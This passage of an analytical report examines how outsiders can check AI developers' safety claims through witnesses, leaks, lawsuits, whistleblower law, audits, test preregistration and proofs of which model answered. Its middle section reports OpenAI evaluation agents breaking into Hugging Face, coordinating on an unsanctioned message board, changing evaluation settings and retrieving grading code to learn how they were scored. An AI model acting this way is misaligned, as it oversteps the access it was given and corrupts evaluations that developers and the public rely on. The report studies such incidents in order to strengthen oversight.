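Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a company cut a particular safety test short, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an employee in a position to see this would report it 80% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. The employee's report then multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, which raises the probability to 50%. A report from a second employee who observed the testing separately multiplies the odds by 4 again. If the second employee is only repeating the first, they would say the same thing whether or not it was true, so their report leaves the odds unchanged.

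Often the analyst doesn't know which kind of witness the second one is. If there is a probability *d* that the second is only repeating the first, the multiplier is

(*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.8) ÷ (*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.2).

When *d* is one half, this comes to 1.5.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the test was cut short |
|---|---|---|
| No witness | 1 | 20% |
| One witness | 4 | 50% |
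| Two, the second repeating the first | 4 × 1 | 50% |
| Two, with an even chance that the second is repeating the first | 4 × 1.5 | 60% |
| Two who saw it separately | 4 × 4 | 80% |

Criddle's eight sources count as anywhere from one witness to eight, depending on how many had worked to the short deadlines themselves. OpenAI's concession is stronger evidence than several more anonymous sources would be, because the company had no reason to repeat a damaging rumour about itself.

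Retellings can also add claims that the witness never made. 新智元 linked Robinson's resignation to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a few days earlier, and presented both as signs of an unprecedented upheaval inside the company. Bot Mutiny points out that TechCrunch reported no connection between them. A reader who relied on 新智元's account might have counted the dismissals as support for Robinson's criticisms.

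### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Computers recorded much of what happened, so the evidence for this incident doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

Hugging Face had the only records that OpenAI did not control. But those records couldn't show what the agents were trying to achieve, or how many other agents were involved without touching Hugging Face's servers.

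METR supplied much of that in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them (58%) had joined the attack, too many to blame on one faulty agent. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That conclusion is less certain than the counts, because METR had to infer the agents' aims from their behaviour and written reasoning.

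OpenAI also disclosed an incident that no outsider could have discovered. In an account that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* in November, the company said that on 19 July five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The account is easy to believe because a company has little to gain from making this up. If a model can change the settings of its own test or read the code that grades it, the score can be wrong even if everyone at the company reports it honestly. This doesn't mean that any published score was affected, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask how the company checked.

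METR's account of what the agents wrote is not independent of OpenAI's, because an outside investigator has to get such messages from the developer. If OpenAI's systems had failed to record some of the agents, both accounts would understate the activity. METR did interpret the messages independently, and Hugging Face's logs could provide a separate check on whatever reached its servers.

Robinson also mentioned the intrusion. In 新智元's retelling, he wrote that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards and that they soon failed again. By that account, the monitoring system raised an alarm but nothing shut the model down, and the training run continued until somebody stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. This is his most specific claim about safeguards in the retelling, and OpenAI could confirm or refute it from its logs. Until then, its weight depends on whether Robinson saw the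 records himself or heard the story from a colleague, and on how faithfully the dramatised retelling reproduces his words.

### What lawsuits add

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI had already called the break-in a "warning shot", accepting that it was serious but not that it was foreseeable.

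A complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose its contents at least as selectively as marketers choose theirs. The suit may become more informative if OpenAI has to hand over documents and its staff have to testify under oath. To show that the attack was foreseeable, California would need evidence of what OpenAI knew before July, such as warnings from employees or reviews of how well the test was isolated. Companies don't normally include such records in a system card.

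Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has already produced evidence of this kind. Musk, who co-founded the company, sued in 2024 over its move away from its non-profit origins. In October 2025, lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he had written for the board in 2023, before it briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) describes one item in the memo. Altman had told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the new GPT-4 Turbo model didn't need to go through the joint safety board. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he denied saying this.

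The memo, the testimony and the screenshots carry different weight. Sutskever's charge in the memo that Altman lied is an allegation. Sutskever testified under oath that most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati, and that he had not checked some of what she told him with other people who would have known. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. The screenshots are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, whatever anyone remembers now.

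A director who read the memo and then spoke to Murati would have heard largely from the same witness twice. The lawyer was a second witness, because he knew directly what advice he had given. The exchange is evidence of a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without one.

OpenAI responded to the wider accusations in March 2024, when it announced the results of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that concerns about product safety or security did not lead the board to remove Altman. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report, so readers can't see what the firm concluded about the GPT-4 Turbo episode. The published conclusion is also about the board's motives, so it doesn't rule out that Altman misreported or misunderstood the legal advice.

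Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, which gives them a reason to be accurate, much as the threat of investor lawsuits gave Anthropic a reason to be accurate in its prospectus. But the public record of a trial is selective too. Musk owns a competing AI business, and each side's lawyers file the exhibits that help their client.

### Who is free to speak

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that departing staff had to promise in writing never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI dropped the terms that year. So the silence of people who left before then is almost no evidence that they were content with OpenAI's testing.

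Staff are still bound by ordinary confidentiality duties. OpenAI said that the three researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies. 爱范儿 reports that Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal. Without knowing what kind it was, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or punishing people for revealing a safety problem. Colleagues who are unsure may decide to keep quiet about safety problems as well as trade secrets.

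California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars the developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents and who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. One possible breach is a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knew that a safety report had seriously understated such a risk could tell the state's attorney general. The act protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. It probably wouldn't protect an employee who knew only that a company had run a programming benchmark ten times and published the best score, because that score has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches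 of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

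## Proposals for giving auditors access

Leaks and lawsuits reveal only parts of a company's records, usually after something has gone wrong. An auditor who could read those records routinely might catch a misleading figure before anyone relied on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives a detailed plan for outside auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims using its non-public information. Several of its authors work at organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research. Those organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan.

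### Auditing a whole company

The plan's eight design principles cover which risks to audit, how much of the company to examine, how confident an auditor can claim to be, what access the auditor needs, how often to repeat the work, who may do it, what methods to use and how to report the results. The risks to audit are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

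Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. The released model may be well controlled while staff use a riskier one in-house. A company can also loosen a filter after the audit without changing the model. Each audit certificate would therefore list the model version and safety settings it applied to, and would lapse if either changed.

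Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company picked, and would keep enough notes for another auditor to repeat the work. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Auditors can apply Grossman and Milgrom's argument for inferring bad news from silence better than the public can, because they know exactly what they asked for.

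### Four levels of assurance

The plan defines four levels of audit. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one model through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Already |
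| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, records of how the company divides its computing, and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | Every model's parameters, the training data, and any system, decision or member of staff | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Logs that nobody can secretly alter, the chips themselves, and sites inspected without warning | Possibly late 2027 |

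Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Cost should not stop the largest companies.

At level 1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company tells it. It can run its own test for a danger that the company left out of its report, but it wouldn't learn that the company had already run that test and hidden the result, or that the public was getting a different version of the model than the one it tested.

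A level 2 auditor checks that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, which would have exposed the switch between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and reads a sample of the logs, which can catch a company that reports only its best runs. Suppose a company has 100 test logs and left five bad results out of its report. An auditor who reads 20 logs at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five, but the chance may be zero if the company picks the 20.

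A level 3 audit should reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect small hidden jobs on a company's chips only at level 4. A safety test is a small job, so it would take a level 4 audit to find out whether a company is lying about how many times it ran one.

The plan lets companies fix problems before the auditor publishes, so even an honest audit may look better when published than it did in draft. These fixes are good for safety, but readers need to know what the auditor originally found. METR addressed this in its spring 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report by publishing versions from before and after the expected corrections.

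### METR's terms with Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, got further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. But it warned that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

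For a similar review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a separate pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

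Anthropic kept more control over the misalignment review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October 2026, because it could veto the whole document. The reviewers had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement on 15 October, and they expected different terms in future.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the new arrangement as "employee-like access". Six METR staff got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto. The Ukrainian news site Internetua reports that Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, but that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

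METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published on 5 November, had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose these redactions under the approach to transparency it had set out in October. It describes this as a right and not a duty, so readers also depend on METR choosing to use it. METR did so here, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Most of the work predated the October announcement, so the heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will apply the narrower categories.

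That assessment falls between levels 1 and 2. The eleven weeks, the interviews and the internal records fit level 2, but METR relied on Anthropic's scores for unreleased models instead of reproducing a sample of those scores. Anthropic also dropped the planned check on how it split computing power between safety and capabilities, and a level 2 auditor would expect to see records of that split.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

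### What the law compels

Unlike METR, which works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, the European Commission can act without a developer's agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or by other means, including the source code. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

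On paper, these powers are stronger than any that METR has. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could dispute the Commission's right to inspect a model that only its own staff use.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires disclosure but not outside audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new leading model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. These summaries cover unreleased models but aren't public.

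Under the act, companies may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a company redacted honestly.

### Registering tests in advance

A company can comply with the California act without publishing how many times it ran a test. Advance registration would close that gap. Before testing, the company would file a dated plan stating the question, model version, settings, number of runs and the result that would count as a failure. Afterwards it would publish every run, including abandoned ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success. The full count of runs is this report's addition.

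Suppose a model complies with 3% of harmful requests. A company that tests it with 100 such requests has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the company runs the test 20 times with fresh requests, it has a 62% chance of getting at least one clean run to publish. A reader who saw all 20 runs would find about 60 failures in 2,000 requests.

Registration takes little beyond staff time, and medical researchers have used it for more than two decades. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration began, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other changes in how researchers ran trials may explain part of the drop.

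Registration is easier to cheat in AI than in drug trials. A drug trial is hard to hide because it takes years and involves hospitals, but a company can run an AI test privately in an afternoon and register it only if it likes the result. Auditors would need the tamper-proof logs of level 4 to rule this out.

As a simpler safeguard, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their private tests to independent organisations, which would run them, keep the questions secret and publish the results. The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily. A company could still practise on a test it wrote, but at least the number of official runs and their settings would be known.

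### Proving which model answered

Even a properly registered result can mislead customers if the company gives them a different model. The easiest check is to compare the two models' answers statistically. If the audited model gives a certain answer to a question 60% of the time and the public version gives it 50% of the time, an auditor who asks about 260 times has a 90% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of check in level 2. It needs only ordinary access to the public version, but it would miss a change that didn't affect answers to the chosen questions.

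For stronger proof, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the audited model, a short fingerprint calculated from all its parameters. Changing even one parameter gives a different hash. The company then has to prove that a given answer came from a model with the published hash.

One way to give auditors access is to run the model in a secure enclave, a sealed mode on certain chips that lets the hardware sign a statement of what software it loaded. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 10% for typical queries on Nvidia's H100. However, Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried a related enclave system for confidential evaluations only on small models outside commercial use. Users also have to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

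A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a model with the published hash produced an answer, without revealing the model's parameters or requiring trust in a chip. In 2024 the system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow to do for every answer in a commercial service. An auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers after the company had given them. If 1% of the answers came from a substitute model, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

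A valid proof shows only which model answered, not whether the model is safe or whether the company kept the same filters around it.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Anthropic withholds evidence because it could help malicious actors or competitors. The same concern calls for caution about auditors, since an auditor may work with several competitors and hackers may attack it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive in either case, but treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

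Auditors can limit each person's access to confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to small groups within METR. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material on company premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do before a merger. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions, whereas Anthropic made the final decision on them in METR's November assessment.

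These measures make it safer for an auditor to see biological test questions or training methods, but they don't help the public check the auditor's reasoning.

### Whether auditors can stay independent

Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Brundage and colleagues insist that payment must not depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still be lenient with a company that could hire it again. They would bar lead auditors from owning the company's shares and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

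Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. The usual limit in other fields is 10 or 15%. An auditor would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, and there are few leading AI developers. They accept that AI may need a higher limit. They also propose a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

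METR avoids the payment problem by taking no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, but it still depends on the companies for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

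METR published serious criticisms of both 2026 risk reports, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. Gyges is right, however, that METR lacks authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but unlike those examiners, METR has no legal powers.

Some critics also attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Such ties could bias an evaluator toward alarmism, or toward a company whose staff share them. Using several auditors with different backgrounds would reduce both risks.

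### False reassurance

An audit can also reassure people more than it should. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls auditing valuable but considers talk of it premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. If an auditor confirmed that a company ran such a test as described, readers might conclude that the model was safe.

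Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by making auditors state the level of assurance and what they left out. One of their sample level 1 conclusions is that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new cyberattacks. That wording is suitably narrow, but a company could shorten it to "independently audited" in a launch announcement. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders can't examine. The more a company redacts, the less an audit can help develop those standards.
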